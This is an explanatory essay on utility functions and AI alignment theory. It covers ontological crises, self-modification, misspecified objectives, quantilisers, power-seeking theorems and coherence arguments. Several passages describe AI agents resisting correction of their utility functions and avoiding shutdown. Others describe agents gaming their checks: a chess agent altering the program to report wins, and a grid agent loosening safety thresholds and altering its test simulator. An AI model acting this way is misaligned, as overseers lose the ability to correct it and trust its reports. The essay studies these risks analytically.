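Wentworth expects the problem to be solvable for some concepts. Anyone who examines one tree learns something about other trees, so even an alien with a very different model could notice the pattern. *Natural Latents* (2025) develops this idea by giving conditions under which a concept in one model is sure to translate into another. Roughly, the concept must account for how several observable parts of the world are related, and you must be able to work it out even without some of those parts. The level of a river with many gauges along its bank comes close to meeting both conditions, because it explains why the gauges rise and fall together and you can still work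 it out if one breaks.

Concepts of this kind will survive the change to a new theory if the old theory predicted certain parts of the world correctly. The temperature-controlling agent may therefore be able to keep its goal, because a quantum model must still account for thermometer readings. But people may also value things that don't meet the conditions, and the agents still have to find out which concepts in the old and new theories match.

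### Whether an agent keeps its utility function

An agent might also be able to change its utility function deliberately. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system would avoid this, because its goal is more likely to be achieved if its future self still pursues it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed that whether an agent avoids it depends on how the agent evaluates the future. In the paper's model, the agent chooses at each step both an ordinary action and the utility function it will use at the next step.

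"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" compares three kinds of agent that can change their own utility function. A *realistic* agent scores the future with its current utility function and predicts that changing this function would change its later actions. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its current utility function but assumes that modifying itself won't change how it acts.

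Suppose the farmer can take a drug tonight that will make every state of the field seem worth 10 tomorrow. A farmer who has taken it won't care what happens to the field and will set the gate at random. The three kinds of farmer expect the following utilities for tomorrow:

| Farmer | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 5 | 0.33 |
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |

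The realistic farmer refuses the drug and the hedonistic farmer takes it. The ignorant farmer has no preference and so might take it by accident.

In the paper's example, an AI plays chess by typing its moves and discovers a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent types the command. It then has no reason to play well, and in the worst case it might care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility. A realistic agent doesn't type the command, because its future self would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions according to its original utility function. The agent may still change itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster.

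Hibbard had already proved a similar result for agents that change themselves only when they expect a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues removed this condition, so their result still holds if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. Neither result implies that an agent will refuse to improve its world model. Hibbard explains that an agent evaluates a model by how well it explains the past, but evaluates a change of goal by looking ahead.

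The theorem assumes that the agent knows what its changes to itself will do. A realistic farmer who mistook the drug for an aspirin might still take it. The theorem also assumes that the world doesn't respond to the changes themselves. This excludes Häggström's paperclip maximiser, which accepts a new goal because a more powerful AI offers it paperclips in exchange. The theorem covers only changes that the agent makes, not changes that other people make to it.

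An agent that keeps its utility function may still tamper with its observations. The agent that scores the gauge's reading would refuse the drug, because after taking it the agent might stop covering the gauge. Everitt and colleagues note that their chess agent could alter the chess program to report wins without changing its own utility function.

Keeping the utility function is also a problem if the function is wrong. Suppose the farmer's designers realise that a flood should be worth −30, not −10. With the corrected utilities, the farmer would leave the gate shut. Under the current utilities, that is worse than opening it halfway, so a realistic farmer would resist the correction. For the same reason, an agent that is supposed to learn its values by gradually changing its utility function may prefer to stop learning.

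The theorem also avoids ontological crises, because its utility functions are defined over actions and observations. The farmer with the new soil model can't keep the old utility function, since the new model has no state called "watered". The farmer first has to choose a translation between the old states and the new ones, and the old utilities may not determine which translation is right.

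## How the choice of utility function shapes the outcome

An agent that can barely affect the world does little good or harm, whatever its utility function. As it gets better at finding and carrying out plans, the outcome depends more on what its utility function ranks highest and less on the state the world started in.

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump that steers like this without being an agent. It contains a time machine, and its user chooses how likely the machine is to reset time after each outcome. If the user flips a fair coin with the reset probability at 99% for heads and 1% for tails, the odds of tails rise from 1:1 to 99:1. The pump does this without planning, by multiplying each outcome's original probability by its chance of avoiding a reset and then rescaling the results to add up to one.

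Suppose the farmer and the duck-keeper each point a pump at the field. A weak pump doubles the relative odds of an outcome for every 10 units of utility, and a strong pump doubles them for every single unit. The chance of a flood is then:

| User and default | No pump | Weak pump | Strong pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer, random gate setting | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Farmer, gatekeeper who usually leaves it shut | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
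| Duck-keeper, random gate setting | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Duck-keeper, gatekeeper who usually leaves it shut | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

With weak pumps, the default can matter more than the utility function. The duck-keeper wants floods and the farmer doesn't, yet the duck-keeper who starts from the gatekeeper's habits gets fewer floods than the farmer who starts from a random setting. The default hardly matters when the pump is strong. It would still matter if the desired outcome were almost impossible, because Yudkowsky's pump breaks down before producing anything too unlikely.

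### A wish and the likeliest way to fulfil it

In Yudkowsky's story, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and the user's elderly mother is inside. The pump can't take instructions in English, so the user gives it a photograph of her and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump also has a button for regrets and avoids futures in which someone presses it, but a burning beam kills the user before they can press it.

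The reset rule explains why the pump favours such routes. Suppose that, without the pump, there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion throwing her out and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a rescue. If the wish is only for her to be outside, the pump raises both chances by the same factor, so the explosion remains ten times as likely as the rescue. A wish for distance favours the explosion even more. The wish sounds safe because people asked to help would never consider blowing up the building.

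In Yudkowsky's "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", a user asks a device to get their mother out of a burning building, and it does so with an explosion that kills her. The user could forbid explosions, but then she might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Each new rule prevents one bad outcome but leaves others possible. The user also cares about her health, whether the rescue traumatises her, and what happens to the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes all of human morality.

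I think this claim is too strong to apply to every device. The farmer's utility function consists of three numbers and works well, because the gate has only three settings and none does anything strange. Yudkowsky makes an exception for genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent. The danger grows with the number of ways a device can reach its goal. He notes that a more powerful pump could increase the mother's distance with a nuclear weapon or by throwing her out of the Solar System.

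Yudkowsky's argument is about how complicated a superintelligent AI's goal would have to be. In a note from May 2024, he rejects the interpretation that such an AI would be unable to understand or predict human values. An AI that could judge outcomes as people do might help us write a better utility function, but we would still have to get an agent to pursue it.

### Leaving out something that matters

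A utility function can also cause harm by leaving out something that matters. Suppose a river supplies 10 units of water a day, and an agent sends A units to a field and B units to a village. The true value of this allocation is A × B. At first, the field and the village get 2 units each, and the other 6 flow out to sea. The agent's utility function depends only on A.

| Field (A) | Village (B) | True value |
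|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 4.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The agent raises the true value as long as there is spare water. Once the field has 8 units, any more must come from the village, and the true value falls from 16 to 0. Anyone who tested the agent only during the first stage would have seen its score and the true value rise together. The final state doesn't depend on the starting state. An agent that began with 1 unit for the field and 7 for the village would still end with 10 for the field and 0 for the village.

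The computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out in 2014 that when a system optimises an objective that depends on only some of the variables it can affect, it will often push the others to extreme values. If we care about one of those other variables, the result may be very bad.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this is certain to happen. In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and more of any attribute is better for people. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all keep rising together, and each attribute has a minimum. The agent's utility function rises with every attribute it includes but leaves out at least one.

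Their first result is that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its utility function will be at its minimum. If one were higher, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute it scores. Minimising the omitted attributes may do no harm. If the true value of the water were A + B instead of A × B, the agent would finish with a value of 10, the best possible.

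Their main theorem gives conditions under which people end up worse off than any level you care to name:

- For any level of utility, the states that are possible and at least that good form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

The first condition is also necessary. Without it, there is some incomplete utility function that an agent could pursue forever while the true utility kept returning to an acceptable level. A + B fails this condition when the attributes have no minimum, because a gain in A can make up for any loss in B. The second condition limits how far the true utility can fall. In the water example, it can't go below 0 because the village can't have a negative amount of water.

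Diminishing returns are enough to meet the first condition if the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and if raising any attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources. As an attribute increases, the utility added by each extra unit of resources must keep falling until it is almost zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only the first two in its objective. The designers' total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same thing happens with any other pair of attributes. But the theorem is about the eventual outcome, so an agent that stopped early could still be useful.

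### How much a safe utility function has to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares two robots that know nothing about what people want. The first moves according to a randomly initialised neural network, so it falls over and lies on the floor. It is safe only because it is incompetent. The second is superintelligent and maximises a random reward function, and it may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

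They then ask how much information about people's true reward function $r^*$ must go into the stated one, $\hat r$, for a highly capable agent to be safe. Their answer is a lower bound on the mutual information:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\,KL(v\,\|\,w)$$

Here $v$ is the lowest average value that counts as safe, and $w$ is the value you would expect from optimising an unrelated reward function, plus half a standard deviation. The divergence is between two coins that land heads with probabilities $v$ and $w$. A capable agent that tries to bring about a particular outcome has some chance of succeeding, averaged over the environments it might face, and $p$ is this average chance for the outcome where it is highest.

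If $v$ is 0.5 and $w$ is 0.01, the divergence is 2.33 bits. If $p$ is also one in a million, the stated function must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about the true one. That is only about 290 kilobytes, but the amount depends heavily on these values, and Marklund and colleagues expect it to be far larger. They suggest specifying one complete course of events might take terabytes, and that most such courses will turn out to be unattainable, so the designer would need to supply millions or billions of safe alternatives.

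The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that an ankle-deep flood is bad doesn't help you predict whether a knee-deep one is. People's values aren't like this, so Marklund and colleagues offer a second version in which outcomes fall into groups, and everything in a group is equally good. They argue that $p$ could be just as small for a group as for a single outcome, but this requires every outcome in a group to be equally attainable. It should normally be easier to reach some member of a large group than one particular member. I therefore find the theorem more convincing as an explanation of why competence is dangerous than as an estimate of how much designers would have to specify.

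In one example, an AI maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns after a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Designers who noticed either trick could rule it out, but they can't list every possible trick in advance.

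### When a wrong utility function does little harm

A mistake in the utility function has no effect if it leaves the best action the same. The farmer opens the gate halfway when a flood is worth −10, and would do the same for any value between −25 and about 8. Getting this number somewhat wrong therefore doesn't change what the farmer does, at least while the gate has only three settings.

Errors in the utility function do little harm if they are small for every outcome. Suppose the stated utility of every outcome is within 1 unit of the true utility. The agent may overrate the action it chooses by up to 1 unit and underrate the best action by up to 1 unit, so it loses at most 2 units of expected utility compared with the best action.

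When a utility function omits a value, its error can be small in every state the designers have seen and large in others. If the village has always had 2 units of water, a utility function of 2A has been exactly right every day. If the agent then takes all the water for the field, the function gives 20, but the true value is 0.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest several ways to stop the agent from reaching such states. One is to make it leave the omitted attributes alone. If the village keeps its 2 units, 2A stays correct and the agent finishes with a true value of 16. But designers who don't know what they have left out may find it hard to tell an agent not to affect it.

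Another approach is to keep changing the utility function. When the field has 8 units and the village has 2, one more unit would add 8 to the true value in the village but only 2 in the field. The designers could then switch the agent's goal from A to B. If they stopped it after it had moved three units, the field and the village would each have 5, and the true value would be 25, the highest possible.

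Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that an agent can produce reliable improvements in this way if its objective always contains the attributes that people currently value most per unit of resources. The agent must also not waste resources or change the world too quickly between corrections. A wasteful agent might destroy most of the village's water to gain a drop for the field, and in the worst case the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The agent must also accept the corrections, but agents that judge changes by their current utility function have a reason to resist them.

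### Maximising less

If the harm comes from extreme plans, we could build agents that don't look for the best plan. A *satisficer*, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, accepts any plan that is good enough. If the water agent accepts any plan that gives the field at least 8 units, it might stop at 8, with a true value of 16. But giving the field all 10 units also meets the target, and the rule doesn't favour either plan. A satisficer's safety therefore depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans.

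The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a more precise rule in 2016. A *quantiliser* starts with a distribution of actions that we trust, such as the things a person might do in the same situation. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ and picks one of them at random, in proportion to its original probability. If $\gamma(a)$ is the original probability of action $a$, its new probability is at most $\gamma(a)/q$. For any cost $c$ that is never negative, this gives

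$$\text{expected cost} \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

A quantiliser that picks from the top tenth can therefore cause at most ten times as much harm, on average, as the person it imitates. The bound holds for every such harm, including those nobody thought to put in the utility function.

Suppose a human water manager always leaves the village 2 units and gives the field anything from 2 to 8 whole units at random. On one day in 1,000, however, the manager makes a mistake and gives the field everything. Quantisers of different strengths would do the following:

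| Fraction kept | Average for the field | Chance of leaving the village dry | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (imitates the manager) | 5.0 | 0.1% | 10.0 |
| Top 10% | 8.0 | 1% | 15.8 |
| Top 1% | 8.2 | 10% | 14.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 10 | 100% | 0 |

Choosing from the top 10% does much better than the manager, but stronger selection does worse, because the manager's rare mistake makes up a larger share of the remaining choices. Even the 1% risk adds up if the quantiliser chooses afresh each day. The village then has a 63% chance of running dry at least once in 100 days, compared with 10% under the manager.

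The drawback is that a quantiliser rarely does anything that is very unlikely under its starting distribution. The best division, with 5 units each, never appears in the table because the manager never tries it. Similarly, if a person would think of a new cure only once in a billion attempts, a quantiliser that keeps the top 1% would find it at most once in ten million. Marklund and colleagues note that superintelligence is promising because it could do things that people don't know how to do, and a quantiliser gives up that ability.

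A related theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that is penalised for moving away from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. The penalty is a KL divergence, and the agent follows the same kind of rule as the Outcome Pump, in which a policy's probability grows exponentially with its expected reward. As long as the uninformed policies don't always do equally well, some reward function and some strength of optimisation will beat them, even if the designer can convey only a tiny amount of information about the true reward. The theorem doesn't specify which strength to use, or guarantee that a particular reward function will help at any strength.

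AI developers already use versions of this idea. They often penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour during reinforcement learning, or stop training early. Marklund and colleagues point out that both methods also limit how much good the system can do.

### Goals that most utility functions share

We can predict some things about a capable agent without knowing its utility function. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One action lets the agent choose later among three of them, while another leads straight to the fourth. If every ranking of the four is equally likely, there is a 3/4 chance that the agent's favourite is among the three, in which case it will prefer the first action even if it doesn't value having options for their own sake.

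In 2008, Omohundro argued more broadly that whatever a system's goals are, it will usually achieve them better if it continues to exist, has more resources, and improves its abilities. He concluded that sufficiently advanced systems would tend to pursue all of these, and to preserve their utility functions. Bostrom later called such goals convergent because they make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The key to the locked gate is a small example, since it helps both the farmer and the duck-keeper.

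*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of the claim for environments with a finite number of states. The agent gets a reward for each state it visits and always follows an optimal policy. The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose the end states the agent can reach by going right include a copy of those it can reach by going left, so that we could swap each state on the left with a different state on the right. If a reward function makes it better to go left, swapping the rewards in the same way makes it better to go right. Therefore, at least as many arrangements of the same rewards favour going right as favour going left.

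This result doesn't require the reward function to be random, because it compares each reward function with its own rearrangements. Turner and colleagues apply it to an agent that maximises its long-run average reward and that people can shut down. If shutdown is one end state and the agent could otherwise reach many others, most rearrangements make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, a player that dies can reach only the "game over" screen, while one that survives can still reach thousands of end states. An incentive to avoid shutdown would make it harder to correct an agent repeatedly, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend, or to switch it off when it goes wrong.

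But "most" counts every rearrangement equally, whereas designers usually try to specify a good reward function, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem also applies only to optimal policies in environments that the agent can fully observe, and trained agents are rarely optimal. Irregular chance effects can also break the symmetry that the theorem relies on. Turner and colleagues caution that they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

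Seeking power isn't always the best route, even if we define a state's power as, roughly, the average reward that an optimal agent could get from there across a range of reward functions. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a single end state has a power of 1/2, and a state that offers a choice between two end states has a power of 2/3. In one example, the agent can move to a state with a power of 3/4 or one with a power of 2/3. The less powerful state is the better choice with probability 2/3, because moving to the more powerful one is usually a detour.

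Under this definition, an agent's power also includes options it doesn't know how to use. For example, some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but that doesn't give you the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second measure based on the policies an agent can find. On this measure, an agent can gain power by learning more about the world.

### Whether power is a convergent goal

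Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, discusses recent criticism of arguments that AI agents will seek power, including work by the philosophers J. Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad. Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without giving anything up, he argues, it is useful by definition, so calling it a convergent goal isn't interesting. Thorstad examined the formal results from reinforcement learning and concluded that they don't strongly support worries about catastrophe. Both hold that the existing arguments don't establish that AI agents will seek power, though neither claims to have shown that they won't.

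Tarsney replies to Gallow by defining power without referring to the agent's ends. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. For example, a farmer with the key can still leave the gate shut or choose any other setting. Tarsney proves that an agent with a random utility function is more likely to choose the wider range when that range includes everything in the narrower one. The agent is almost certain to do so if the wider range extends beyond the narrower one in every direction. The key doesn't meet this stronger condition, since the brick-dryer gains nothing from it.

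The result implies that an agent will accept some risk to gain power if more power would let it do better. The farmer expects 5 with the key and 2 without it. If fetching the key might break the gate and flood the field, the farmer should still go as long as the chance of this is below 20%. Survival also fits the definition, because an agent that no longer exists has only one lottery left, and it could probably have had that lottery by staying alive and doing nothing. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore it.

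However, real choices usually open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what random agents will prefer. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one of them, and the other three are then equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, and each of the rest has a chance of 1/6. Two agents would value these situations as follows:

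| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The first agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, and the second wants a better chance of the one good outcome. No single ranking of the situations by "power" predicts both choices.

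Tarsney thinks the argument is most useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power is at least as good as any other position for every utility-maximising agent, and coming close to it is nearly as good. In a world with many strong competitors, seeking power is risky and means giving up other things, so the argument is much less useful for prediction.

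I think Tarsney's reply answers the objection that the claim is true by definition, but the utility functions of real AI systems might be very different from random ones, and Tarsney doesn't claim they will be similar. For example, designers might manage to give an agent an aversion to seeking power. The orthogonality thesis implies only that intelligence alone won't produce that aversion.

An agent can gain power without taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, some friends are ordering a pizza, and each would go along with whatever the others suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. The farmer and the duck-keeper are in a different position because they disagree about the field and there is only one key.

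## Whether real agents have utility functions

If an agent is a program that calculates expected utilities, we can find its utility function by reading the code. People, markets and language models have no explicit utility function that we can find this way. We could still say that such a system has a utility function if it acts as though it were maximising one, which is all that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. But without further restrictions, any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function.

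### A utility function for anything

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), gives a simple recipe for finding such a function. Take any policy, and let $h$ be the history so far:

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy would take action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Any policy maximises a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does at each step and less to anything else. Suppose a gatekeeper shuts the sluice gate on Mondays, opens it halfway on Tuesdays and opens it fully on all other days, without ever thinking about the field. He perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to a shut gate on a Monday, a half-open gate on a Tuesday and a fully open gate on any other day, and less to any other setting.

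Shah was responding to an argument about advanced AI that starts from *coherence arguments*. These aim to show that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy when another would have been better in some situations and worse in none. A superintelligent agent would presumably correct any such failure that people could notice, so to us it should look like an expected-utility maximiser. Many people think such maximisers would be dangerous.

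Shah replied that the dangers come from goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The gatekeeper maximises a utility function but doesn't favour any state of the field. We therefore can't infer that an agent is goal-directed from its intelligence alone. Shah treats the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed agents as a separate argument.

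Most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem's conditions are about gambles, so the recipe doesn't make the theorem empty. If we see only what an agent does in a world without chance, the main condition left is transitivity, which is easy to meet because we can always rank the history the agent chose above the ones it didn't.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One such connection is prediction. Shah's recipe copies the policy entry by entry, so we can't write down the utility function until we know what the system will do. The farmer's utility function has only three numbers, and with a world model we can use it to predict what the farmer will do at each river level, even after someone installs a wider gate. Yudkowsky's rule is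 to suppose a mind only when this shortens the total description. We would therefore attribute a goal to the farmer but not to the gatekeeper, whose calendar is already the shortest description.

### Caring only about how things end

Another way to exclude the recipe is to let utility depend only on the final state. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) does this for an agent that acts over several steps. The agent knows the current state, which together with its action determines the next state.

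For example, suppose an agent can change the field every hour from any of its three states (dry, watered or flooded) to any other. The best policy for the farmer is to always water it. Now suppose the agent always leaves the field as it is. It leaves a dry field dry, although it could have watered or flooded it, so if this policy is optimal, a dry field must be at least as good as the other two. The same reasoning applies to a watered field and a flooded one, so all three must be equally good. The policy is therefore optimal only for someone who doesn't care which state the field is in, and every policy is optimal for that person.

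A less extreme policy can fit a more interesting utility function. If the agent drains the field when it is flooded and otherwise leaves it alone, the function must assign dry and watered the same utility, but it can assign both a higher utility than flooded.

To prove the general theorem, we work backwards and give each earlier state the value of the best ending the agent could reach from it. Suppose that, at the same step, the policy sometimes chooses state X over Y and sometimes Y over X. If the policy is optimal, the best endings from X and Y must be equally good, and so must the endings that the policy reaches from them. Each such inconsistency therefore makes two final states equal in value. If these equalities link all the final states, the policy is optimal only for someone who is indifferent between them all; otherwise, it is also optimal for someone who prefers some final states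 to others.

Maximising utility is therefore a real restriction on agents that act now to influence something later. The restriction disappears if we can also assign rewards to the earlier steps, because we could then reward whatever the policy does. One author says in a comment that a system with a strong influence on distant parts of the world must approximately maximise a utility function over those parts.

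The proof doesn't work if the agent is uncertain about the current state, and it doesn't derive the agent's probabilities. A commenter objected that it also assumes the agent is trying to maximise a utility over outcomes, which is much of what coherence arguments are supposed to establish. I think this is a serious objection to using the theorem to predict how AI systems will behave, because the theorem describes what it takes to steer towards a final state, and an agent can be good at other things. For example, a caretaker told to leave a field exactly as they found it could do so perfectly, although no utility function over the field's final state explains their behaviour.

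### Money pumps

Coherence arguments often rely on *money pumps*, which are series of trades that make an agent pay for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), describes a professor who has three possible contracts:

| Contract | Post | Salary in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | 5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | 5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | 6,000 |

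The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because the more senior post is worth a slightly lower salary. But they prefer C to A, because C pays much more. They start with A and pay the dean 20 dollars to swap it for C. They then pay another 20 dollars to swap C for B, and 20 more to swap B for A. They now have their original contract and are 60 dollars poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades.

A professor who knew about all three offers in advance could avoid this by working backwards. They would accept the third offer if they reached it, so accepting the second would leave them with A after paying 60 dollars in total, while refusing it would leave them with C after paying only 20. They prefer C to A, so they accept the first offer and refuse the second.

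Gustafsson therefore uses a different series of offers. The dean first offers to end the meeting if the professor pays 20 dollars to keep A. If they refuse, he will offer to swap A for B, and if they refuse that too, he will offer to swap A for C. The professor would accept the last offer, so refusing the second would leave them with C. They prefer B to C, so they would accept the second offer, which means that refusing the first would leave them with B. If they prefer A to B strongly enough, they pay the 20 dollars, even though they could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

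The professor could avoid the charge of inconsistency by treating "A, after giving up the chance to keep A for free" as a different outcome from plain A. But if we can always divide outcomes this finely, no series of choices is ever inconsistent, which is also the problem with Shah's recipe. Gustafsson answers this by treating two outcomes as the same if a rational agent would have to be indifferent between them.

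In *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, Schwarz thinks this problem affects the whole approach. An outcome has to include everything the agent cares about, and an agent might care about how it reached the outcome. The same outcome then might not be able to appear at two points in a series of trades, so nobody could construct the money pump. He suggests testing decision rules on an agent that cares only about money. If a rule makes this agent lose money needlessly, it isn't a good general rule. Expected utility is plausibly the simplest rule that passes the test, but Schwarz says many details are still missing.

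Even if money pumps show what rationality requires, we can use them to predict what real agents will do only if something removes the agents that lose out. Levine suggests that competition might do this over time, since agents that pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started end up poorer. Training can have a similar effect if it scores an AI system on its results. An agent can lose out even without an opponent who offers it bad trades, because ordinary life also presents it with series of choices.

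This kind of selection works against agents that waste what they value. Whether only expected-utility maximisers would survive it depends on whether every other kind of agent is wasteful.

### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that an agent can fail to maximise expected utility without risking a strategy that is worse by its own standards. He examines the theorems cited in coherence arguments and finds that none of them proves otherwise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about such strategies. Arguments about losing bets restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does cover such strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

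Completeness, the condition that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them, is the weak point in the case that real agents have utility functions. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. You might prefer neither, even if a dollar is added to the egg. If you were indifferent, the extra dollar would make you choose the egg, so you instead have what he calls a *preferential gap*. An agent with such gaps can't be an expected-utility maximiser, because if two options had the same expected utility, improving one would make the agent prefer it.

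A money pump can exploit gaps too. Someone with the egg might swap it for the album, since they don't prefer the egg. They might then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since they don't prefer the album to that either, and end up a dollar poorer. Their preferences allow both trades but don't require them. Thornley says they can protect themselves by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. Having given up the egg, they would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album.

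If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming, this policy never makes it act against its preferences. An agent that looks ahead wouldn't give up the egg if everything it could get afterwards were worse, so the policy allows at least one option at the later choice. The agent can't prefer an option that is worse than the egg to the allowed one, because by transitivity the allowed one would then be worse than the egg too.

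The gap also affects the other money pumps. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Gustafsson says his argument for continuity is not quite a money pump.

### Avoiding losses and missing gains

An agent can avoid sure losses and still miss sure gains. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes these two kinds of efficiency, and one speaker argues that the stronger kind, taking every sure gain, is much rarer.

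*Why Not Subagents?* argues that gaps cause an agent to miss gains, and that it therefore has a reason to fill them. Wentworth had earlier claimed that incomplete preferences needn't be a disadvantage, but he changed his mind. The post describes two people who share a pizza and can each veto any change of topping. Three of the toppings have these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
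| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of these. Suppose that on half the evenings they have a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second. John's average utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. If they agree in advance to allow both swaps, the averages rise to 2 and 2.5. They still have anchovy on half the evenings, but on the others they have pepperoni instead of mushroom.

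If one kind of evening is more common, they can keep the amount of anchovy the same by leaving some vetoes to chance. For example, if they start with mushroom on three evenings out of four, David can always allow his swap while John allows his with probability 1/3. The post concludes that a system with gaps of this kind has a reason to make agreements until it acts like a single utility maximiser. It also mentions some weaknesses in the argument. If John and David expect different offers, they may not be able to agree on the odds. They also have to think ahead when they make the agreement, although the argument assumes they ignore the future when they trade.

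Thornley replied in a comment under *Why Not Subagents* that the argument covers only one way for an agent with preference gaps to make decisions, in which the agent refuses any trade that leaves it worse off by at least one of its utility functions. An agent that used his policy instead could make both swaps without an agreement, because it doesn't prefer mushroom to anchovy or anchovy to pepperoni. It would get the same gains and keep its preference gaps.

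I think Thornley is right that an agent can avoid waste without complete preferences, but the disagreement is smaller in practice than it sounds. If an agent knows all its options and never ends up with one that is worse than another it could have had, there is always a complete ranking that puts its choice at the top. The agent will look like a maximiser in that situation, but it may seem to have a different ranking in the next one, and then no single utility function would predict what it does under new conditions.

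### Goals, beliefs and mistakes

Even if an agent does have a fixed utility function, we may not be able to identify it from what the agent does. Suppose we see someone leave the sluice gate shut. Several explanations fit:

| What they want | What they believe about the gate | How they choose |
|---|---|---|
| A dry field | The truth | The best setting |
| A flooded field | That "shut" and "fully open" are the other way round | The best setting |
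| Anything except a dry field | The truth | The worst setting |
| Nothing in particular | Anything | By habit |

Without further assumptions, an agent's behaviour isn't enough to distinguish its goal from its world model. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made a similar argument about goals and mistakes in 2018. They modelled an agent as a reward function and a planner that turns it into behaviour, and showed that more than one such pair can produce the same behaviour.

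More observations can rule out some explanations. For example, someone who falsely believes that a setting will water a field will probably try another one after seeing the field stay dry. But an agent that always maximises a utility function $u$ behaves exactly like one that always minimises $-u$, in every environment. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help, because a minus sign adds almost nothing to the description. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that we need assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that we can't get these from observation.

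We normally make such assumptions without noticing. Nobody who saw a person shut the gate would suppose that they were trying to do as badly as possible. We know a lot about the mistakes people make, but much less about those of an unfamiliar AI system. A wrong guess could have serious consequences. An AI that wanted to help the person in the third row but mistook them for a brick-dryer would keep their field dry.

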